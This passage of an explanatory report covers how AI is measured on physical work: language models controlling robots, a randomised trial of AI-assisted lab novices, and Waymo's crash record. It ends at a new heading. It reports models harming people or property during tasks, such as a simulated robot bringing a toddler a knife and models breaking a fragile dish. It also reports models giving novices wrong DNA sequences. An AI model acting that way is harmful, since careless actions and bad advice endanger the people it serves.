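| Toy piano | The last keys pressed match the given melody |
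| Chess | The robot plays the move that gives checkmate and lets go of the piece |
| Abacus | The beads show the correct sum |
| Box to shelf | The box rests on the right shelf |
| Dishwasher | The dish rests in the rack |
| Laundry | Every piece is in the drum |
| Conveyor | The part sits fully in place on the cart that the conveyor brings |
| Pour-over coffee | At least 150 ml goes through the dripper, with at most 5% spilled |
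| Watering plants | Every pot gets at least 60 ml, with at most 20% spilled |
| Warehouse navigation | The robot reaches its goal without moving a package |

Each model gets five practice runs per task and keeps only the notes and code it writes during them. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. An attempt earns 100 points for full success and fewer for partial progress.

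GPT-6.2 Astra, the November successor to GPT-6 Astra, came first among nine models with 71.0 points. It fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and the other ten points came from partial credit. All nine models got full marks in warehouse navigation, and GPT-6.2 Astra also got full marks on the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks. Those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. On the other six, it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts (35%). If covering a task means succeeding in all ten attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra covers 40% of this task set.

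In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that none of the nine language models controlling a robot got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, ten per model, only five dishes ended up in the rack. Laurente-Ticong identifies grasping as the main problem. Whenever a robot got a box onto a shelf, it had squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate trial with a fragile dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although they had information that it was fragile.

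The full marks for navigation also need a caveat, because a separate controller kept the robot balanced. That setup is closer to Anthropic's high-level tests than to the ones in which models had to keep a humanoid upright themselves.

Another November test shows more clearly what a body adds to the difficulty. Robots' Last Exam uses whole workflows based on O*NET tasks, such as preparing a drink in a simulated café. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* gives these results for nine models:

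| Test | Best result |
|---|---|
| Separate steps, each from a prepared starting position | 46 of 80 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Whole workflows with free-floating grippers | 5 of 16 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Whole workflows with a simulated two-armed robot | 0 of 16 (all models) |

A free-floating gripper can approach a cup from any direction, but a real arm's elbow may hit the counter. GPT-6.2 Astra finished only one workflow with the grippers, despite its large lead on Artificial Analysis's tasks. The ranking of models evidently depends on the choice of tasks in robot control too.

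### The model and its harness share the score

Robocurve, a two-person company founded in 2026, tests AI on real robots and publishes its testing software, according to Y Combinator's *Robocurve*. The company found that a different harness raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the six easiest RoboDojo tasks from 66% to 97%.

A language model needs a harness to control a robot. This software determines which images the model receives, which commands it can send and what the arm does while the model generates a response. A result therefore depends on both the model and the harness. Robocurve kept the model, Astra, fixed and changed the harness, so the scores of 66% and 97% each measure Astra with a particular set of tools rather than Astra alone.

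An experiment with real arms and three fallen bottles suggests how this works. Robocurve used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to develop tools that let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, instead of waiting for a new model response after each. Laurente-Ticong reports the results, and the last row follows from them:

| Standing three bottles upright | Original harness | New harness |
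|---|---|---|
| Successes | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median completion time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Model cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |
| Model cost per success | $329 | $12.72 |

Ten trials per harness is a small sample, but if the harnesses were equally good, all five failures would occur with the same harness only about 3% of the time. A coding agent helped write the new tools, so they are also an example of digital skill helping with a physical task.

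Giving every model the same harness makes a comparison fairer, though that harness may still suit some models better than others. The problem also arises outside robotics. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

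A specialised policy is still much cheaper to run. Suppose π0.5 needs two attempts at 67 seconds each, in line with its results on RoboDojo's real robots, and runs on a chip that rents for $2 an hour. It would then set the bottles upright in about two and a quarter minutes, for less than 10 cents of computing. Astra with the better harness takes roughly twice as long and costs over 100 times as much, but it didn't fail in ten attempts, and nobody had to collect 100 demonstrations first.

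A success rate can also depend on willingness to try as well as ability. Robocurve's RoboHarm test gave three AI systems 20 attempts at each of five dangerous instructions, such as putting a metal screwdriver in a toaster. According to Origo's *Nyugtalanító kísérlet* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 refused on safety grounds in 20 of its 100 attempts, while the specialised policy MolmoAct2 never refused but often couldn't do what it was told. An assessor therefore has to score refusals and failures separately.

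### Does skill at a computer predict skill with a robot?

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares 21 language models' coding test results with their ratings for robot control. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, combines many benchmarks into one index, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of outscoring another model on the same benchmark. Models that score higher on coding tests usually have higher robot control ratings too, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

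On its own, this is weak evidence of transfer, since newer models tend to be better at almost everything. The exceptions are more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points above what its coding results would predict, enough to multiply its odds against a rival about ninefold. Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above. Allowing for general intelligence as well as coding hardly changes either figure. Two recent upgrades show how loose the connection has become:

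| Upgrade | Average coding percentile | Change in robot rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 79 to 86 | +317 |
| Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon | 64 to 84 | +70 |

Playground suggests that some companies now train their models specifically to control robots, though public results can't confirm it. In June, Ilie and colleagues attributed Claude's progress in robotics to general improvement rather than a concerted effort on robotics. Both explanations could have been right when they were published. If Playground's is right, the newest scores are poor evidence that digital skill carries over to physical tasks, because the models would have been trained on robot control directly.

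Results for earlier models are clearer, and they differ by type of skill. On the simulated benchmark RoboColiseum, four general models beat specialised policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised policy at jobs such as opening doors and pouring, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it until it was given a hint to hold the handles. *VICTR* (2026) describes a similar split in a small trial with real robot arms. GPT-6 Astra always identified the right objects and what each was for, even on a robot it had never controlled, but specialised policies were better at carrying out the movements. Demonstrations also helped Astra less than they helped π0.5.

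Good behaviour may carry over to robots less well than object recognition does. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in everyday situations, first in written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the hypotheticals. With the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the 30% isn't a forecast for real homes. They trace many of the failures to models misunderstanding their surroundings, which written hypotheticals can't test because they describe the surroundings to the model.

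### Will general models replace specialised policies?

Roboticists disagree about whether a single large model could handle both reasoning and movement, and Astra has sharpened the disagreement. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that one model could well become good at both. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doubted that Astra would take over everything, because it is slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is far too big to run on a robot.

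The history of the field supports Shen's point about speed. In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model only to break a chore into steps, and other software controlled the robot's movements. A year later, Google trained a language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations to make RT-2, which produced movements directly. Its largest version had 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), needed four chips outside the robot, and could send only one to three commands a second. Developers then built smaller models to control robots. Physical Intelligence's π0 has 3.3 billion parameters, while GPT-6 Astra probably has trillions. π0 takes 73 milliseconds to plan one second of movement.

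In Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, a 30-second locomotion run with a simulated humanoid took 250 calls to Astra at about 40 seconds each, or more than two and three-quarter hours of waiting. A real humanoid would have fallen over during the first call. An arm fixed to a table can usually wait, so latency mostly wastes time. When Robocurve asked Claude Opus 5 to put a block into a bowl covered by a piece of paper, the model took seven minutes, compared with seven seconds for a specialised model.

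A robot that depends on a data centre still needs onboard computing to keep it safe when the connection drops. A faster data centre would shorten the robot's wait for a response but wouldn't remove that need.

Having the large model do its work in advance avoids both problems. Claude Opus 5.5 helped develop programs for eight tasks on a two-armed robot. The robot succeeded in 221 of 240 trials with no language model connected, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026). *ρ Robotics Harness Optimization* also removes the language model from the control loop. Its program, improved over repeated rounds, solved 490 of 700 trials, compared with 210 for one that Codex wrote in a single try. Such programs are fast and cheap to run, but they may fail when something happens that the programmer didn't anticipate.

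Meanwhile, specialised policies are becoming more general. In August, the robotics companies Generalist and Skild each showed a model that could do a task after a single human demonstration. Generalist's model also removed a piece of paper covering a bowl, without being told to, before putting a block inside.

Large language models currently do best on leaderboards when speed doesn't matter. On NVIDIA's RoboLab, the top two systems are language-model agents, with success rates of 86% and 57%, and the best of the others reaches 51%. Across the five benchmarks that Playground tracks, the share of tasks on which the top policy succeeds at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months. This is a fairly strict measure of coverage. But on the hardest real-robot tasks that Playground tracks, the best language model finishes about one in ten, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed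 task.

Playground calculates that if the pace since September continued for a year, the model would finish nine in ten of those tasks, at about three minutes and $12 each. The savings in time and money would come entirely from failing less often. A single attempt would take as long as it does now, which is too slow to catch a falling glass. The estimate of the recent pace depends heavily on two models released within eight days of each other, so extrapolating it over a year is fragile.

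Wang Xingxing, who runs the Chinese robot maker Unitree, is more optimistic. In August, Wang thought a breakthrough in general robot control might take a decade, but after Astra's release said it could come within one or two years, perhaps with GPT-7, according to TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027*. The proposed standard for a breakthrough is that robots complete 80% of assigned tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places. Wang has a commercial interest in the forecast, but the standard is specific enough to check. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from a November robotics conference, found the year's progress hard for non-experts to notice. It also quotes a roboticist who thought even a finished general-purpose robot brain would be only about a fifth of the way to having a real effect on the world.

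General models look unlikely to replace specialised robot controllers completely in the next few years, at least for walking and fast handling, because today's large models are hundreds of times too slow. They may well take over much sooner for table-top work that can tolerate pauses, especially if they write most of the control software beforehand. The small program or policy running on the robot would then still be specialised, but a general model would have made it.

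## Laboratory novices helped by AI: written tests against bench work

AI can also do part of a physical job by telling a person what to do, as when an economist repaired the plumbing at home with Claude's advice. This needs no robot, but the result depends on the person as well as the AI, so a test of such work measures both.

The best evidence comes from biology laboratories, which researchers have studied because they worry AI might help untrained people make dangerous viruses. In 2025, language models beat most experts on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting. But that summer, novices with language models completed a set of bench tasks no more often than novices with only the internet.

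### What the person contributes

Even if a language model's advice is always correct, the novice has to understand it, handle the materials, notice when something looks wrong and describe it to the model. Some of this takes tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down or teach. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak describe three kinds: somatic knowledge, which is muscle memory and other bodily skill; weak tacit knowledge, which is expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't; and communal knowledge, which is spread across a team. A language model may be able to supply much of the weak tacit knowledge, but it can't supply bodily skill.

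Jia and her co-authors at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio think people overrate the barrier. They estimate that a beginner learns basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years.

A simple way to separate the two contributions is:

chance of success = chance of a sound plan × chance of carrying out a sound plan

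A written test gives evidence only about the first factor. A bench trial measures the product of the factors, so we can't tell from a low result which factor was low.

### What the written tests show

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments, and it excludes explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that 172 of the questions require an image. According to a post for METR (2026) by a co-author of the bench trial, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

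The experts scored only 21.1% on the questions without images, so beating them is less impressive than it sounds. Many questions have several correct answers, and a partly correct selection normally gets no credit. A model could beat nearly every expert and still get about half the questions wrong, which matters to a novice who can't tell good answers from bad ones.

A written test also gives the model some help, because the question's writer has already noticed the problem and described it in technical language. A novice at the bench may not realise that anything is wrong. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test that removes some of this help by giving AI agents raw data from 100 routine tasks.

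Novices do much better on written tests when they have a language model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. The only exception was the Long-Form Virology test, on which novices scored 0.534 with models and 0.582 without, a difference small enough to be chance.

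### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. All received four hours of training in using language models. Then 77 were randomly assigned to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

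The study had five tasks, all using non-pathogenic materials: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. Assessors didn't know which group each sample came from. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks, which were cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production.

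| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Risk ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture, everyone | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | P = 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | P = 0.025 |

The risk ratio is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them. Its interval runs from a three-quarters reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling, so the main result is compatible with models substantially hindering or substantially helping novices.

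The secondary results tend to favour the participants who had access to language models. They succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and did slightly better on four of the five tasks. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

The P value of 0.025 for regular attenders is weaker evidence than it looks. Hong and colleagues tested only for a benefit from the models, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05. They also ran tests on several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests.

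The group with AI models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked within the tasks. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* counts 16 of 17.) Anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist, and the 22 steps are not independent evidence.

If a task counts as covered when at least half of the participants complete it, novices with models covered one of the three core tasks, and so did novices without them.

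### Has the result held with newer models?

When the trial began, the available models included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available on August 7, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the trial ended. All of these are now well behind the best models. Nobody appears to have published a randomised bench trial with 2026 models, so it is unknown whether the result still holds.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, published more worrying findings in December 2025. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times more likely with AI than with the internet alone to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Writing a protocol is a digital task, but the institute also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have AI. That is compatible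 with Active Site's result, since a few of its participants also succeeded, both with and without AI. We can't tell whether AI helped without knowing how many novices would have succeeded without it.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that forecasters who had seen the 2025 result gave a median prediction of 7% success for the group with AI models if the trial were repeated in 2026. In a group of 77, that would be about one more success than in 2025, a difference too small for a trial of this size to distinguish from chance.

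### Was it the hands or the advice?

Lack of manual skill seems the obvious explanation, and the results of the DNA assembly task at first appeared to confirm it. Participants had to work out which of the supplied pieces of DNA fitted together, a digital task, and then join them at the bench. Of the 60 participants who had language models and requested materials, 56 seemed to have chosen the right pieces, but only 12 succeeded.

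Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, checked the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many people had requested several pieces, with the right ones among them, and then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis gives these figures for the 77 people with models:

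| How far they got with DNA assembly | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Final plan could not have worked | 31 |
| Workable plan, but failed at the bench | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 77 participants, 29 (38%) had a workable plan, and 12 of those 29 (41%) carried it out, for an overall success rate of 16%. Success would have risen to 41% if everyone had had a workable plan and the same bench skill as those 29, and to 38% if everyone had kept the same plans but made no mistakes at the bench. Advice and execution therefore limited success about equally. The 41% may be too high for the whole group, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench.

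The models often caused the bad plans by giving wrong sequences and recommending unsuitable materials. This helps explain why people with models did about as well as people with only the internet. Those with models requested materials sooner, but they requested the correct ones no more often.

The results for each task also differed from what Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial. They expected models to raise success at DNA assembly from 58.5% to 85.5%, and at cell culture only from 53% to 58%. The models didn't help participants finish DNA assembly, despite its large digital part, while cell culture, which depends on careful handling and a trained eye, showed a gain of 13.5 percentage points. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the bench trial with the study of written tests and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical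 work. That may be true on average, but it doesn't fit the results within this trial.

### Three other explanations

Some participants probably used the models badly. In the group with models, 40% never uploaded an image, although most questions on the Virology Capabilities Test include one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video shows how to move the hands.

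People who used the models more didn't clearly do better at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, 95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). This is weak evidence either way, since the interval is wide and people who were struggling may have asked more questions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do, and that newer models avoid several of the consequential mistakes. A novice today may therefore need less skill to get good advice, which is a reason to expect AI to help more in a repeat of the trial.

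The tasks were also too hard for both groups. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the three core tasks, almost three times the actual share. When nearly everyone fails, even good advice is unlikely to make a visible difference in the final count. Cell culture was an exception, since more than half of each group completed it.

Low success rates also made the trial too small. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

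n = 8.57 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with models, and 8.57 corresponds to a 90% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided 5% test. For the expected rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, this gives 72 people, close to the 75 that Hong and colleagues planned for. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 350 people in each group.

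The trial is therefore better evidence about how few novices succeed than about how much AI helps them. With 4 successes in 77, the true success rate with models was probably between about 2% and 13%, well below the 27% that the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey expected. Virologists had a median forecast of 40%, the furthest off of any group. But forecasters expected success rates of 27% with models and 12% without, and the ratio between them, 2.25, lies within the trial's interval.

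The most likely explanation is that 2025 models gave bad advice on important digital steps of tasks that were already very hard for beginners. Poor manual skill also mattered, though less than the headline result suggests. A third group advised by an experienced biologist over the phone would have helped to separate these causes, much as having a person teleoperate a robot helps to show whether its body or its policy limits its performance. If novices with expert advice had also failed, the AI's advice would not have been the main problem.

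### Using the two kinds of test in a risk assessment

Written tests are most useful for ruling out danger. When models knew less than experts, a company could reasonably argue that they added little to what a determined person could find out alone. Companies can no longer make that argument, because models now beat experts on most such tests. But a high score doesn't show that a novice could do the laboratory work with a model's help.

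Results also differ between written tests. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them what to do next. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met only 40.8% of the criteria, which reflected what the laboratory had decided. The task involved no bench work, so a lack of manual skill can't explain that score. An assessor who relies on one written test may therefore misjudge AI's ability in even the digital part of laboratory work.

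Active Site's bench trial can support a claim about novices using mid-2025 models on particular tasks. The models had no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), so the result is an estimate of what the models could do without that protection. A fully equipped laboratory and separate, partly simplified tasks made the work easier than it would be outside the trial. The eight-week limit, the lack of help from other people and a ban on studying the subject at home made it harder. It isn't clear which effect was larger.

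The trial also can't support conclusions about trained biologists, who are better at spotting bad advice. In a separate project, OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to test GPT-5's suggestions for improving a laboratory method over several rounds of real experiments. The project tested whether GPT-5's suggestions were useful, but not whether a beginner could carry them out. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, even professionals seem to get less from AI at the bench.

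The forecasters treated the trial as relevant but limited evidence. After learning the result, they lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. For a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate was 0.7%, roughly double the original 0.3%.

Trials are too slow to run before every model release. Four new frontier models came out during this one. The co-author writing for METR proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether assessors are still interpreting the written tests used in between correctly. The trial cost $1.9 million, against an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, but money is less of an obstacle than finding experienced staff. Repeating the trial with 75 people in each group and the same main outcome would probably fail to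 detect even a doubling of the success rate. Future trials need either many more participants or a main outcome that more than one novice in fifteen can reach, such as progress through the steps.

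## Robotaxis: measuring a physical skill on public roads

Active Site's trial produced nine successes among 153 people, too few to show whether AI had helped. Driverless cars supply far more data. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, on streets shared with human drivers.

Driving is a narrow physical skill, since it doesn't involve manipulating objects. A taxi driver can also lift a suitcase into the boot, which a robotaxi can't do.

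### Making two crash rates comparable

Waymo counts its vehicles involved in crashes, no matter who was at fault, and divides by the miles they drove without a human driver. It calculates the rate for people from police reports and official traffic estimates. Both rates have to count vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes for people and vehicles for robotaxis would make robotaxis look almost twice as bad by comparison.

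The human baseline comes from the counties where Waymo operates and excludes freeways. Waymo weights this baseline toward the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

Crash reporting is harder to match between robotaxis and human drivers. Until June 2025, federal rules required robotaxi companies to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. People usually have to report only crashes that cause injuries or more than about $1,000 in damage, and many don't report even those. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo therefore focuses on more serious outcomes and adjusts the human injury rate upward,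 assuming that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police.

The next table shows the results through June 2026. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages, and the intervals don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome | Waymo vehicles | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
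| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The reduction is largest where the car's own decisions matter most. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. This improvement is smaller, probably because a car can do little about the driver behind it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

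### An independent check, and a different human baseline

The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), the study behind the IIHS summary. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024, and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo cars with no driver had 64 of those crashes over 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had (95% interval 60% to 75%). They also had 81% fewer injury crashes.

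The 81% is close to Waymo's 82%, but the two studies use very different human baselines. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at about 1.3. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap, since removing it would still leave Waymo's rate at 4.6. Most of the rest is probably because Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas, whereas Waymo weights its figure towards the busy streets its cars use.

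The next table keeps Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and changes only the people it is compared with.

| Human baseline | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own | 3.77 | 82% |
| Waymo's own, without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
| Teoh and colleagues' | 1.51 | 56% |

The last row is unfair to Waymo. It counts every alleged injury in robotaxi crashes but only police-reported injuries in human drivers' crashes, and it compares Waymo's driving in dense districts with human driving across whole urban areas. Teoh and colleagues avoid the first problem by applying a similar reporting standard to both, and they get 81%. Even in the last row, Waymo has fewer than half as many injury crashes as human drivers, so the finding that it has fewer looks secure, but the exact percentage is much less certain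 than the narrow intervals suggest.

Results also vary by city. For all police-reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues found a 76% reduction in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but that was based on two crashes.

### What 271 million miles can show about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even this mileage is barely enough to study them. If a car has a chance p of a fatal crash in each mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

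e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

In their 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this to the American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They found that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher.

Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far. But it only publishes a combined count of deaths and serious injuries, and it says it hasn't driven enough to test deaths on their own. The number of deaths matters because a single one would raise the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the distance needed from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

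The national death rate is also a poor baseline for city streets. In Teoh and colleagues' data, people driving in Waymo's areas, excluding freeways, were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about six in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars were no safer, the chance of doing as well as each result below would be:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Chance of that many or fewer at the human rate |
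|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 6.3% |

With this baseline, zero or one fatal crash would be good evidence that the cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers are. Two would fall just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes through 2024, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same 50 million miles.

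Fatality figures also depend on which deaths are counted. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas in August, after the period these figures cover. A count of all fatal crashes involving a Waymo would include it, even if the robotaxi could have done nothing to prevent it.

Answering more precise questions takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet whose death rate was 20% below the human one would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving it. Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, driving 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years, although the fleet is growing.

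The miles driven so far are therefore enough to show that Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than local drivers on the same kinds of street. They are probably enough to show the same for serious injuries, though that result depends on only about three crashes. They are too few to measure the death rate with any precision.

### The permitted roads are a choice of tasks

A person with a driving licence can try a snowy mountain pass, but Waymo offers rides only in areas it has chosen, and in California the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must also approve them. In November 2025, the DMV extended Waymo's permit to the whole San Francisco Bay Area, Sacramento and most of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

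The safety figures cover an even narrower set of driving tasks than the service does. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts 15 metropolitan areas with driverless rides, but the safety comparison uses only five (Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta), none of which gets much snow. The comparison also excludes freeways, where human drivers in the areas Teoh and colleagues studied had 22% of their police-reported crashes.

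Matching by road type isn't perfect either. Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo may have driven more on slow streets, where crashes tend to do less harm. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. If robotaxis do more of their driving late at night, when crash rates are higher, a comparison that ignores the time of day makes them look less safe than they are. Nobody has published the human mileage data needed to adjust for this.

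This limits what the 82% covers, but it doesn't invalidate the comparison, which excludes freeways for human drivers too. Waymo's record provides little evidence about driving on rural roads or in snow, just as a GDPval score provides little evidence about bedside nursing.

It also doesn't apply to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human Uber drivers. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers, but Cruise had a much higher one. Tesla's system, whose slow improvement METR measured, would also need its own comparison.

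### Construction zones and the freeway ban

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. At the launch, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", as Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, reports. The following year went roughly like this:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
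| May | Waymo pauses freeway rides after cars drive into construction zones |
| June | Waymo recalls nearly 3,900 cars and reports more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones |
| July | Freeway rides resume |
| November 5 | Three cars enter a closed construction zone on US Route 101 |
| November 6 | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are slowing traffic |
| November 11 | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides nationwide |

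*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the California DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety, citing their repeated incursions into construction zones. Waymo said that the incidents involved no collisions or injuries. They would therefore not have counted toward its injury crash rate, even if that rate had included freeways. Crash rates don't include cases where a car drives past construction workers and happens to miss them.

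An average can also hide a situation that the car always gets wrong. Suppose a car meets some unusual hazard once every million miles, fails every time, and injures someone in one failure out of ten. Its rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77 injury crashes per million miles, which is still 80% below the human rate, down from 82%. But if the car were scored on a list of driving tasks, it would fail completely on handling that hazard.

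Other rare situations have caused trouble. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists a recall of about 3,000 cars in December 2025 for passing stopped school buses, and a pause in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. Most people also make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, but they don't all make the same one. A fleet with shared software can repeat an error, as when three cars entered the same closure, but one successful correction can also fix every car.

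GHSA, which represents state highway safety offices, urged people in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* to judge the cars by millions of miles of data and not by a single viral video. That is good advice about overall safety, but it's a weak argument against the freeway ban. California was responding to a problem that had recurred after Waymo tried to fix it, and the safety figures leave out the roads where it occurred.

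### Remote assistance and the word "autonomous"

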